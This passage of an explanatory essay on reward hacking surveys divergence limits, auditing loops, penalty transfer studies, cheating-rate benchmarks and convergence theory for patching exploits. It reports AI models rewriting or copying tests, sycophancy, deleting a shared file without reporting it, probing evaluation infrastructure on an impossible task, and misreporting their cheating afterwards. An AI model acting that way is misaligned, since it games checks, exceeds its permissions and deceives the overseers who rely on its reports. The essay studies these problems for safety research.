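With a correlation r of 0.9, a proxy gain g of 1 and a divergence χ² of 1, the true gain is at least 0.9 − √0.19, or about 0.46 standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues apply the same inequality with the two rewards swapped and get a lower bound of (g − √((1 − r²)χ²))/r, which is about 0.63 here.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, sharpen the first formula by replacing χ² with χ² − g². They can do this because the remainder E is uncorrelated with the proxy, so the part of the policy's shift that raises the proxy has no effect on E. The table keeps the correlation at 0.9 and the proxy gain at 1.

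| Divergence from the reference policy | Guaranteed true gain, simple bound | Guaranteed true gain, sharper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| 6 | −0.17 | −0.07 |

The sharper bound guarantees more improvement at small divergences, but both it and Laidlaw and colleagues' bound reach zero at the same divergence, about 5.3. Beyond that point, a policy that scores better on the proxy could be worse than the reference policy.

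The derivation doesn't require identifying any exploits, but designers must know the correlation r, which means measuring the true objective on trusted behaviour. Liu and colleagues note that there is no principled way to choose r when it is uncertain. The guarantee also fails if the new policy does anything the reference policy never does, because the divergence is then infinite. Finally, the bound can be too conservative to use. Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case in which some policy beats the reference policy on both rewards, yet no policy has a guaranteed gain above zero.

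### Limiting what a system visits or how it acts

Developers of language models already limit distance, but they measure it differently. In the standard method, as Wang and colleagues describe it, training maximises the reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the new model from a reference model. The KL divergence is the average of log(p/p₀) over the new model's outputs, where p is an output's probability under the new model and p₀ is its probability under the reference model.

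KL divergence increases much less than chi-squared divergence when a new policy makes a rare behaviour more common. Suppose the reference policy uses an exploit 1 time in 10,000 and the new policy uses it 1 time in 10. The KL divergence is about 0.6, while the chi-squared divergence is about 100.

The choice between limiting action probabilities and limiting occupancy measures also matters. Laidlaw and colleagues show this in a simulation of diabetes care whose proxy overweighted the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the reference policy in its actions, but over many steps the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. They also prove that almost no limit based on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

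They then trained policies with both kinds of limit. The table shows the median true reward over five runs when both limits use chi-squared divergence. Higher numbers are better.

| Environment | Reference policy | No limit | Limit on action probabilities | Limit on occupancy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
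| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Limits on occupancy did better than limits on action probabilities in all four environments. In the pandemic and glucose simulations, the action limits prevented the collapse but didn't improve on the reference policy. These results are somewhat optimistic, because each figure comes from the limit strength that gave the best true reward, which designers couldn't measure so freely in practice. In the pandemic simulation, even the policy trained with the occupancy limit missed most of the possible improvement.

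In the fifth environment, a chatbot, the two kinds of limit are equivalent because each conversation consists of a single answer. They differ when a model uses tools or works over many turns, as coding agents do.

Occupancy is also harder to measure. To estimate the divergence, Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to tell the two policies' visits apart. Liu and colleagues found that this network had too little training, so the policies still reached states that the reference policy never visited. Training the network more thoroughly reduced the problem. Liu and colleagues' own method also trains the policy against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. It had better worst-case results than the original method. However, those results leave out any runs that reached unvisited states, where the possible loss has no limit.

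*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) limits the reward estimate instead of the policy. In systems that write several answers and return the highest-scoring one, it lowers the scores of answers whose reward is uncertain. This is meant to stop unusual answers from winning because of a grading error.

### Stopping before the true score falls

Designers can also limit optimisation by ending training early. Moskovitz and colleagues had to measure the true objective to find the point where more training became harmful. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead derives the stopping point from an upper limit on how much the proxy reward can differ from the true one.

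The method relies on the geometry behind Skalse and colleagues' theorem, in which each reward rises in a fixed direction across the space of occupancy measures. Suppose the designers know that the two directions are at most 30 degrees apart. Any training step within 60 degrees of the proxy's direction is then at most 90 degrees from the true reward's direction, so it can't lower the true reward. Early in training, the steps point almost exactly in the proxy's direction. Later, the edges of the space force them to turn away, and training should stop once they turn more than 60 degrees from it.

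In the experiments, this rule prevented a fall in true reward in every case. It also gave up between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment, because it stops as soon as a fall becomes possible, whether or not one would have happened.

### Exploits that stay within the limit

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a limit on KL divergence can fail completely when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as the error grows. A policy can then get an enormous average proxy reward, with a KL divergence close to zero and no gain in true reward, by very occasionally producing an output that the proxy vastly overrates.

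As an invented example, suppose the reference model has a 1/t³ chance of producing an answer that scores at least t. A new model raises that chance to 10/t and otherwise behaves as before, which adds roughly 10 or more to its average score.

| Score of the overrated answers | Chance under the reference model | Chance under the new model | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
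| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | 1.06 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion billion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 100,000,000 |

The more extreme the error, the easier it is to fit within a KL limit. A chi-squared limit would rule out this policy, since its chi-squared divergence grows from row to row. The correlated-proxy bound assumes that rewards have a finite standard deviation, which excludes tails heavy enough to invalidate the bound. Kwa and colleagues note that applying KL divergence to occupancy measures doesn't remove the weakness of KL limits.

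They found little sign that current reward models have heavy tails. Scores from two open models looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for the text that one of these models would score highest. Using the best result 1 percent of the time would have raised the average score by only 0.026, at a KL divergence of 13.35. They prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, loosening the KL penalty can raise true quality without limit, but they acknowledge that errors in practice are probably not independent of quality.

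A different problem arises when the trusted policy is an imitation. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that developers limit a language model's distance from another model that predicts human text, not from the humans themselves. A good predictor has to give some probability to actions that people would in fact never take. Suppose it gives one such action a 1 in 1,000 chance. A new model that matches the predictor exactly has a KL divergence of zero from the predictor but an infinite one from the people. A 1 percent quantilizer built on the same predictor could take the action as often as 1 time in 10.

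The problem is worst in unfamiliar situations, where the predictor has the least evidence. Cohen and colleagues study an idealised predictor that gives more weight to behaviours with short descriptions. "Maximise the reward from now on" has a short description, so the predictor must give that behaviour some weight when something unprecedented happens. A system can therefore wait for such an event and then pursue near-maximal reward while keeping its KL divergence from the predictor limited. More training data barely helps, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring.

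No real model matches this ideal, so Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model with a limit on its KL divergence from Mixtral, an open model. Mixtral tended not to give simple behaviours very low probability, and the trained model exploited this. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. They propose using an imitator that asks for help when uncertain, but they do not yet have a practical version to test.

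### When the limit blocks the best policy

A distance limit can also favour an exploit over honest work. To make a model always give an answer that the reference model gives with probability p, training has to accept a KL divergence of log(1/p). If the reference model rewrites the tests 1 time in 1,000, doing so every time costs 6.9. If it finds the correct repair to a hard bug 1 time in 100,000, always finding it costs 11.5. A limit of 8 would allow the exploit and block the repair. This may be why KL limits help more with garbled text than with simple loopholes. (They had only a weak effect in the experiment with simulated social rules.)

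Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, try to avoid this conflict by checking how each new experience would affect learning. The system first trains on data without exploits and learns to estimate how good a policy is. When a later experience brings an unexpected reward, the method makes two copies of the system, trains one with the experience and one without it, and scores both with the existing estimate. If the copy trained with the experience scores lower, the method discards the experience.

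If the estimate is always within ε of the true value, accepting an experience can make the forecast policy at most 2ε worse than leaving the experience out. The guarantee applies to each decision separately, so it doesn't rule out small losses adding up.

In four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, the method performed about as well as a system trained on the true reward, while ordinary training exploited the proxy. To check whether an occupancy limit could have done the same, Opryshko and colleagues looked for a penalty weight that would rank the best policy above both a cautious starting policy and an exploiting one.

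Often no penalty weight ranked the best policy above both the cautious policy and the exploit. Suppose the cautious policy has a proxy score of 5 at a distance of 0 from the reference policy, the best policy scores 8 at a distance of 3, and the exploit scores 20 at a distance of 6. The best policy beats the cautious one only if the weight is below 1, and beats the exploit only if the weight is above 4, so no weight works. In one version of the test, which used chi-squared divergence and policies with a little random action, a suitable weight existed in 60, 40, 30 and 0 percent of runs in the four grid worlds. These figures come from a calculation on finished policies, not a comparison of two training methods, and a better reference policy might have changed the result.

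The new method has its own drawbacks. Training on the robot tasks took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. Comparing copies helped in only two of the seven tasks, and in the other five, freezing the reward estimate after the first stage worked just as well. In the grid worlds, the method also needed starting data from a version with the exploit removed, which designers can build only if they already know about the exploit. The robot tasks didn't need this data because random movement was unlikely to trigger the exploit.

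Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that their method might not have stopped the boat in CoastRunners from circling the lagoon. If the system had already learned to value the points from the targets along the course, circling would have looked like an improvement.

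## The case that fixes generalise beyond the exploit they were made for

In the five-policy table, banning A leaves B just as attractive. But in real training, making one behaviour less likely usually changes related behaviours too, so a penalty on A might also make B less likely before anyone has seen B. If that happens reliably, a limited number of patches could deal with a much larger number of exploits.

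In his reply to the nearest unblocked strategy argument, Stuart Armstrong imagines a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its designers forbid it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and when they forbid that too, it breaks a red one. Armstrong wanted the robot to infer from these patches that it shouldn't break vases at all. He hoped that a varied enough set of examples would also let a system infer prohibitions very different from the ones it had seen.

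Even a narrow patch requires some generalisation. The patch about white vases works only if the robot recognises white vases in different rooms and lighting, and nobody lists those cases. Marklund and colleagues reached their enormous totals by assuming that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another, which would be false if patches were learned.

A fix may not generalise as intended, because several rules can fit the same examples. Suppose the designers penalise the robot whenever they find a broken vase. "Don't break vases" fits every penalty, but so does "don't leave broken vases where people will find them". The rules differ only when the robot breaks a vase and hides the pieces, which the designers never penalise because they never find out. If rushing saves time, the robot even gets more reward by breaking vases and hiding the pieces. More penalties of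 the same kind won't correct this. Armstrong recognised a similar danger, that a system might learn to manipulate the people supplying the examples.

### Catching and correcting in rounds

Developers may not need a model to learn the right lesson from every fix if they can catch the failures and try again. Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* compares this to bowling with barriers along the gutters, so that a badly aimed ball still reaches the pins. Developers would train a model and audit it in several largely independent ways, such as examining its internal activity and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If an audit found a warning sign, such as a general tendency to tamper with rewards, they would look for the cause, then retrain from an earlier stage with something changed. Monitoring after release would give them further chances to catch problems.

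The plan rests on the hypothesis that the loop will probably produce a model that triggers no warnings after a fairly small number of rounds, and that such a model is very likely to be aligned. Anthropic is not certain of either claim, but argues that developers are unlikely to have a full theory of alignment in time and can succeed without one.

Developers also have to fix the underlying cause of a warning sign, not just suppress the first behaviour that revealed it. In easy cases this might mean redesigning the reward in one environment or removing a batch of badly labelled data. An early example from Anthropic is Claude 3.7, whose partly trained versions exploited rewards on coding tasks. Changes to the later stages of training reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

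Learned patches and bumpers therefore both depend on a model learning the intent behind a fix and not only its wording. A model that had learned to avoid whatever the audits detect would pass every audit.

Repeated auditing can also select for such a model by chance, and the risk depends heavily on the number of audits. Suppose, for example, that each audit catches 80 percent of flawed models, the audits fail independently, and a sound model always passes. Developers retrain until a model passes every audit.

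| Chance that each retraining gives a sound model | Chance that the model that passes two audits is flawed | Chance that the model that passes six audits is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4% | 0.006% |
| 10% | 26% | 0.06% |
| 1% | 80% | 0.6% |

With two audits, a developer whose training rarely works will probably end up releasing a flawed model. Needing many rounds suggests that a developer is in the bottom row. Anthropic makes the same point without numbers, and suggests that developers with a full set of excellent audits might run the loop thousands of times safely, while those with two or three could fail after a few rounds. The figures for six audits hold only if the audits are independent. If all six miss the same kind of flaw, a model with that flaw will pass every time.

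Anthropic limits the argument to systems at roughly the level of human experts. For systems that reason much better than people, it expects to be less confident both that the loop will end and that a model that passes is safe.

### What a penalty taught a small model

*Countdown-Code* tests whether a penalty carries over to exploits it doesn't name. The researchers first trained models to imitate 15,599 solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI model. They had kept every solution that passed the test script, as developers commonly do, and about 1.2 percent of these, fewer than 200, had passed by cheating. When the researchers ran reinforcement learning on eight models without the imitation stage, only two learned to exploit the reward. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was not one of them, but when it had imitated o4-mini first, it cheated on 96.3 percent of problems.

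The habit also spread to HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems not used in the training. In training, the model had rewritten the test script. When it cheated on HumanEval, it mainly copied the expected outputs of the visible tests into the program. Among solutions that passed those tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% in the original model to 38%.

The researchers then repeated the reinforcement learning with a penalty of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 for passing the test without solving the problem. Larger penalties led to less cheating on other problems too. The rate on HumanEval dropped from 38 to 15 percent, and on LeetCodeDataset, a harder set of problems, it dropped from 14 to 3 percent. The model was penalised only for cheating in the number game, yet it also did less of another kind of cheating.

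The penalty may have taught the model something general about cheating, or it may only have stopped reinforcement learning from strengthening a habit that would otherwise have spread. To test which explanation is right, researchers could take a model that already copies test answers on HumanEval, penalise it only for tampering in the number game, and check whether the copying declines. Designers benefit under either explanation, but only the first would show that a patch can remove exploits that already exist elsewhere. The protection was also incomplete, since 15 percent is still five times the original model's rate, and the result comes from a single, fairly small model.

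The expected rewards help explain why larger penalties worked better. With a penalty of p, an exploit received a reward of 1 − p, an honest solution received 1 and an honest failure received 0. If the model can solve a problem with probability s, honest work has a higher expected reward than a reliable exploit only when s is above 1 − p. That threshold is 75 percent with a penalty of 0.25 and 25 percent with a penalty of 0.75. The same penalty therefore becomes more effective as the model gets better at the task.

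The number game also avoids the problem of the hidden vase, because every exploit in the game requires changing a file, and a simple comparison of the files before and after catches all of them. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that when detection is less reliable, penalties can fail to stop an exploit or can teach a model to evade the monitor.

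Deleting the cheating solutions from the imitation data before running the same reinforcement learning worked best. Cheating stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78 percent of problems, the highest figure under any method. This filtering requires an exact test of correctness. The test only has to be run once, on a fixed set of data, but many real tasks have no such test.

Written instructions did much worse. The researchers added to each prompt a rule against modifying the tests, and cheating fell below 20 percent. But the share of problems the model really solved fell to zero under the stricter version of the rule and settled near 40 percent under the milder one.

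The researchers also tried inoculation prompting, which means telling the model to use the loophole during training and removing that instruction afterwards. This is meant to make the model link the exploit to the instruction and not to the task. It nearly eliminated cheating once the instruction was gone, though honest performance fell early in training and recovered only partly.

### Testing a fix on other kinds of exploit

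Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, measured transfer across three kinds of exploitation. One was sycophancy, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user disagrees. The others were padding answers to make them longer and gaming code tests, for example by writing the expected outputs into the program. (Beigi and Jin also worked on IR³, which puts a cap on an estimate of exploitation.)

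The method begins by training two networks against each other. A "hacker" learns to write answers that a fixed reward model overrates, while an "auditor" learns to tell these exploits from good answers. The auditor uses the reward model's internal activity because the final scores don't separate the two. On a set of high-scoring answers, the reward model gave genuine answers an average score of 0.91 and exploits 0.89. The auditor's average confidence that an answer was genuine was 0.89 for the genuine answers and 0.21 for the exploits. The hacker gets a higher reward if it fools the auditor, so each network has to keep improving. The auditor also trains on old exploits so that it can still detect them.

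The researchers then freeze the auditor and train a new model on the reward

R × Aᵞ,

where R is the reward model's score, A is the auditor's confidence and γ sets how severe the correction is. If γ is 2, an answer with a confidence of 0.89 keeps 79 percent of its reward, and one with a confidence of 0.21 keeps about 4 percent. Nobody has to write a rule for each exploit.

Beigi and colleagues also compared the auditor with a more conventional patch, retraining the reward model on the same hacker's exploits. After ordinary reinforcement learning, Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, gamed the code tests 56.9 percent of the time. The rate was 32.3 percent with the retrained reward model and 18.4 percent with the auditor. The model trained with the auditor also solved slightly more problems than the ordinarily trained one. Still, 18.4 percent is well above the model's rate of 3.8 percent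 before any reinforcement learning.

The transfer test used an auditor trained on one kind of exploit during a model's training on another. Lower numbers are better throughout.

| Auditor trained on | Sycophancy | Average answer length (tokens) | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| No auditor | 72.4% | 347 | 61.3% |
| Sycophancy | 38.4% | 178 | 48.2% |
| Padding | 42.1% | 162 | 51.6% |
| Code gaming | 54.8% | 246 | 19.6% |
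| All three | 39.2% | 165 | 21.4% |

An auditor trained only on sycophancy cut the length of answers almost in half. Fixes for sycophancy and padding therefore overlap, perhaps because both exploit a reward model that favours answers people find pleasing. The bottom row also shows that one auditor could cover all three kinds of exploit almost as well as three specialised ones, which is good news for anyone adding fixes over time.

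Transfer to code gaming was much weaker. The sycophancy auditor reduced code gaming only from 61.3 to 48.2 percent. Given one genuine answer and one coding exploit, that auditor would rank them correctly 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Exploits spread more easily than fixes. Training a model only on sycophancy raised its rate of code gaming from 4.2 to 28.3 percent, and training one only on code gaming raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2 to 58.7 percent. A model can therefore carry exploitation from one kind of task to another where the fix for the first barely works.

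The method has other limits. It needs access to the reward model's internal activity, and it assumes that a frozen auditor will keep working because ordinary training puts less pressure on it than the hacker did. It also doesn't address errors in the human preferences the reward model learned from.

### Searching for leaks before training

*MiMo-V2.6* used both ideas in a large training run. Earlier versions of the model had often looked up published repairs when they were supposed to fix a bug themselves. The researchers turned some of these cases into training examples in which the model reconsiders the faulty reasoning and then continues with the task as intended. They added the examples to an earlier stage of training and found that the model behaved better. This is close to Armstrong's proposal, since the model is shown why an action was wrong as well as that it is forbidden.

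The cases also show how treating a shared cause can block several exploits at once. One model installed a newer release of the software and read the repair there. Others downloaded a corrected file, copied the whole updated project, read the discussion of the original bug or checked which later versions existed. Banning these commands one by one would leave room for a sixth method. All five need a network connection, so the team's network isolation blocks them all.

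It doesn't block answers that are already on the machine. To find those, the team used a "hack agent", a model built to exploit each environment before training began. They gave it examples of known exploits and had it search for new ones. The agent found many exploits that the team had not seen in training and that their existing clean-up had missed. They repaired the environments and ran the agent again, which turned up more exploits, and they repeated this until it couldn't find a working exploit in any environment.

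They kept auditing the model's work during training, because a model that is still learning may find shortcuts that the hack agent missed. For coding tasks, a grader also set the reward to zero for any attempt it confirmed as an exploit. Confirmed exploits stayed below 2 percent of attempts throughout the run.

That is a strong practical result, but the final run combined the lessons, the repairs and the zero rewards, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. The figure also leaves out exploits that the audits missed. Each training step used about 25,000 attempts, so a share just under 2 percent could still mean hundreds of confirmed exploits per step.

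### How often current models cheat

If fixes generalise, models from developers who have worked on the problem should cheat less even in situations that those developers never saw. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, can test this because Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

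The table gives the average share of runs in which each model cheated. The figures for the two GPT and two Gemini 4 models come directly from Gray Swan, and the others come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
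| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The seven best-performing models of the 20 tested all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. This is the best evidence that protection against exploitation can extend to new situations, because the developers can't have patched these exact scenarios. It doesn't show what produced the protection, since the models differ in much more than how their developers dealt with exploits.

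Results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) a few months earlier were less encouraging. In its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), models had to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated computer system, within stated rules. An automated monitor looked for actions that broke the rules or fell outside the task, such as searching the internet for the solution or attacking the evaluation software. *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, in The Decoder, gives the rates, each from 475 runs: 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, 11.4 percent for GPT-5.5, 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview.

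These are minimum figures, because the monitor may have missed some attempts. They also aren't directly comparable with Gray Swan's, which cover newer models and different tasks. AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating, and concluded that training methods matter a great deal, which supports the view that developers can reduce exploitation. But the three OpenAI models did not improve steadily from one version to the next, and AISI noted that developers had known about the behaviour for more than a year.

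The models' accounts suggest that they had not fully learned the intent behind the rules. When AISI questioned them afterwards, they didn't reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some said it was allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the task. In other cases, a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, then took the action anyway.

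### Why a low rate is not closure

A low cheating rate shows only that a model seldom chose an exploit in the situations tested, and some remaining exploit may still outscore honest work. Suppose training in the five-policy example stops early, with the system following D and B still allowed. Every test would show a cheating rate of zero, but B would still score higher, and further training could lead the system to it.

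An average can also hide a concentrated problem. A model that cheated in one run out of five on a single scenario, and never on the other 24, would have an average rate of 0.8 percent. Someone whose work resembled that scenario would see cheating 25 times as often as the average. Even a perfect record is limited evidence about rare exploits. A model that cheats in 1 percent of runs still has about a 5 percent chance of completing 300 runs without cheating.

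Models also have more reason to exploit a task when honest work is likely to fail. In *Countdown-Code*, o4-mini sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a correct solution. When AISI accidentally gave one model an impossible task, the model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. No honest policy can score on an impossible task, so any working exploit beats all of them. A test of tasks that a model can usually solve will therefore understate how often the model cheats on harder ones.

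The same may be true of short tests. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 leading models tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or inferring the answer from information stored nearby. Some tasks stand alone and others form chains, so researchers can study whether behaviour changes as the work gets longer.

Instructions can also reduce cheating without eliminating it. In a test reported in *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), warnings against cheating lowered the rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, although some of the remaining cheating moved to a different method.

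### When exploitation generalises instead

Supporters of this view can point to strong evidence that models learn general lessons from training, but the same evidence shows that those lessons can be the wrong ones. InternetUA reports that an Anthropic study of reward-seeking, published in August 2026, found that models which learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. *Countdown-Code* summarises a 2025 case in which Claude models that had learned to exploit coding tests later cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged code meant for safety work.

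A model that has learned to seek reward in general is also the hardest kind to patch. Penalising one exploit reduces the reward from that exploit but doesn't teach the model what the designers wanted, and the incentive to find another is as strong as before. On the patched tasks, the model could behave identically to one that had learned to do the work as intended, as with the two rules about vases. To tell them apart, designers need situations in which an exploit would increase reward and nothing indicates to the model that it would be penalised.

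Early detection therefore matters more than it would if exploits were independent. Training that rewards one exploit for weeks before anyone notices may also strengthen others, and a penalty that removes the first may leave the others in place.

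## Whether the patching loop comes to an end

Whether the patching loop ends depends largely on whether each fix removes many exploits or only the one that prompted it. Mathematicians and computer scientists have studied loops of the same form for decades, in fields such as engineering design and program verification. They have found conditions under which such a loop must stop and examples where it never does.

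### The loop as an algorithm

In its simplest form, the loop has four steps:

1. Find the allowed policy with the highest proxy score.
2. Stop if that policy is acceptable by the true objective.
3. Otherwise, add a patch that removes it, perhaps along with other policies.
4. Go back to step 1.

If the patches remove only unacceptable policies, then any stopping point of the loop is the acceptable policy with the highest proxy score, because that policy outscores everything still allowed and every acceptable policy is still allowed. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) proves the equivalent result for a loop that corrects faults in neural networks.

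The loop can stop while the proxy is still hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition, because step 2 tests only the top policy.

If there are finitely many policies, the loop has to stop, since each round removes at least one. But even a system with 10 states and 4 actions has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. With 20 states it has about 1.1 trillion. As in the five-policy example, designers only need to remove the exploits that outscore the best acceptable policy, but these could still be most of the policies. These counts also leave out policies that choose some actions at random. There are infinitely many of those, and one of them may score best once designers cap a system's average behaviour.

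### How much each patch removes

When there are infinitely many policies, the size of each patch matters. Suppose a policy is a single number between 0 and 1, its proxy score is that number, and only policies up to 0.5 are acceptable. If each patch bans one exact number, designers could ban 1, then 0.99, then 0.999, and never get near 0.5. After the first ban there is no best policy, because some allowed number is always closer to 1, so training would return a number very close to 1. If each patch also removes everything within 0.1 of the banned number, five patches are enough.

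The same reasoning works for a policy described by d numbers, which is a point in a d-dimensional unit cube. Suppose each patch removes every policy that differs from the banned one by at most 0.1 in each number. If we divide the cube into small cubes with sides of 0.1, two policies in the same small cube never differ by more than 0.1 in any number, so a patch on one also removes the other. Each small cube therefore needs at most one patch, and since there are 10ᵈ small cubes, the loop ends after at most 10ᵈ patches.

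| Numbers describing a policy (d) | Most patches the loop can need |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 3 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 10²⁰ |

A proof that the loop ends may be no practical help. At one patch per second, 10²⁰ patches would take about 3 trillion years, and large neural networks have billions of adjustable numbers instead of 20.

Mutapcic and Boyd (2009), in *Cutting-set methods for robust convex optimization with pessimizing oracles*, prove a similar result without assuming a size for each patch. They study engineering designs that must work under a range of conditions. In each round, a computer finds the best design for the conditions listed so far, finds the condition under which that design fails worst, and adds that condition to the list. The loop stops when the worst failure is no larger than a tolerance V.

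Suppose that moving a design by a distance s changes the size of any failure by at most Gs. If a design fails by more than V under some condition, every later design must handle that condition, so it must be more than V/G away. Only a limited number of points can be that far apart inside a ball of radius R with n dimensions. The loop therefore ends within

(2RG/V + 1)ⁿ

rounds. (The published formula lacks the 2, because the proof calculates a volume using a diameter where it needs a radius.) If RG/V is 10, the limit is 9,261 rounds for 3 dimensions and about 3 × 10²⁶ for 20.

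In practice, Mutapcic and Boyd typically needed about 10 rounds. One of their problems was to combine the signals from 40 antennas while suppressing those from unwanted directions, even if each antenna was slightly out of place. The loop finished in 20 rounds and had produced a very good design after 10. The bound is much higher because it assumes that each new condition rules out only a small ball of designs, when it usually rules out a large slice.

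This is encouraging for patching, but their problems are convex, which means their mathematical shape lets a computer reliably find the best design. There is no guarantee of finding the best solution when training a neural network.

### Patches that name a situation

Mathematicians call an optimization problem with finitely many variables and infinitely many constraints a semi-infinite program. Exchange methods solve these problems by keeping a short list of constraints and repeatedly adding the one that the current solution violates most. Mutapcic and Boyd's method is closely related to exchange methods, as is an algorithm that Blankenship and Falk published in 1976.

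Designers can write a patch that requires the system to behave well in a particular situation, instead of one that forbids a particular policy. A single patch of this kind removes every policy that fails in that situation, including policies nobody has seen.

Methods like these can keep getting closer to a solution that satisfies every constraint without reaching one. *A Feasible Point Adaptation of the Blankenship and Falk Algorithm* (2011) deals with this by setting a target score. Under mild assumptions, the modified algorithm takes a finite number of rounds to either find a solution that satisfies every constraint and meets the target, or prove that there isn't one.

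Mutapcic and Boyd give a simpler remedy for designers who already have a design comfortably within every limit. They mix it with the current design. Suppose the current design exceeds its worst limit by 0.1 and the safe design has 0.4 to spare on every limit. A mixture of 80 percent current design and 20 percent safe design exceeds no limit, because 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0. Policies can be mixed the same way when the limits apply to average behaviour.

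Boetius and colleagues study a loop for repairing neural networks. A search program looks for an input on which the network breaks a stated rule. A repair step then changes the network's parameters so that it follows the rule on every input found so far, and the search starts again. Whether the loop must end depends on what is being repaired and how the search works.

| Case | Must the loop end? |
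|---|---|
| Linear model with a linear rule | Yes |
| Single artificial neuron with a linear rule | Yes |
| Neural network, inputs within a bounded range | Unknown |
| Neural network, inputs without bounds | No |
| Any model, if the search may return any violation instead of the worst | No |

The linear model has infinitely many possible settings, but its worst violation always lies at a corner of the range of inputs. There are finitely many corners, so the search eventually runs out of new ones. Whether the search ends here depends on the number of distinct situations in which a system can fail worst, not the number of systems.

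A small example illustrates the bottom row. A single number must be at least as large as every x between 0 and 1, and the loop keeps it as small as the known violations allow. If the search returns the worst violation, x = 1, the loop ends after one correction. But the search could return 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, then 1/3, and so on towards 1/2. Each of these is a real violation, yet the number never exceeds 1/2. A team that patches whichever exploit turns up therefore has a weaker guarantee than one that always finds and patches the worst.

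This theoretical weakness did not show up in Boetius and colleagues' experiments. Stopping the search at the first violation usually made repair faster, both on networks for recognising handwritten digits and on networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. The repair often needed more rounds, but each round took less time.

Counterexample-guided synthesis applies the same loop to writing programs. A learner proposes a program, and an oracle either confirms that it meets a formal specification or returns an example where it fails. Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, note that the loop must end when there are finitely many candidate programs but may not when there are infinitely many. In the finite case, they prove that the number of counterexamples needed is at least the teaching dimension, which is the number of well-chosen examples a teacher needs,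 in the worst case, to single out the right program.

The teaching dimension depends heavily on how orderly the possible rules are. Suppose a rule forbids every speed above some limit between 1 and 99. The highest speed allowed and the lowest speed forbidden are enough to identify it. If the rule could forbid any combination of 100 unrelated actions, the teacher has to show whether each of the 100 is forbidden. What designers want probably falls between these extremes, so it matters a lot whether fixes generalise.

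### Someone has to recognise a bad policy

All these methods depend on step 2, where somebody or something has to tell an exploit from acceptable behaviour. Jha and Seshia assume the oracle always answers correctly. Mutapcic and Boyd warn that an approximate search underestimates failures and can end the loop too early.

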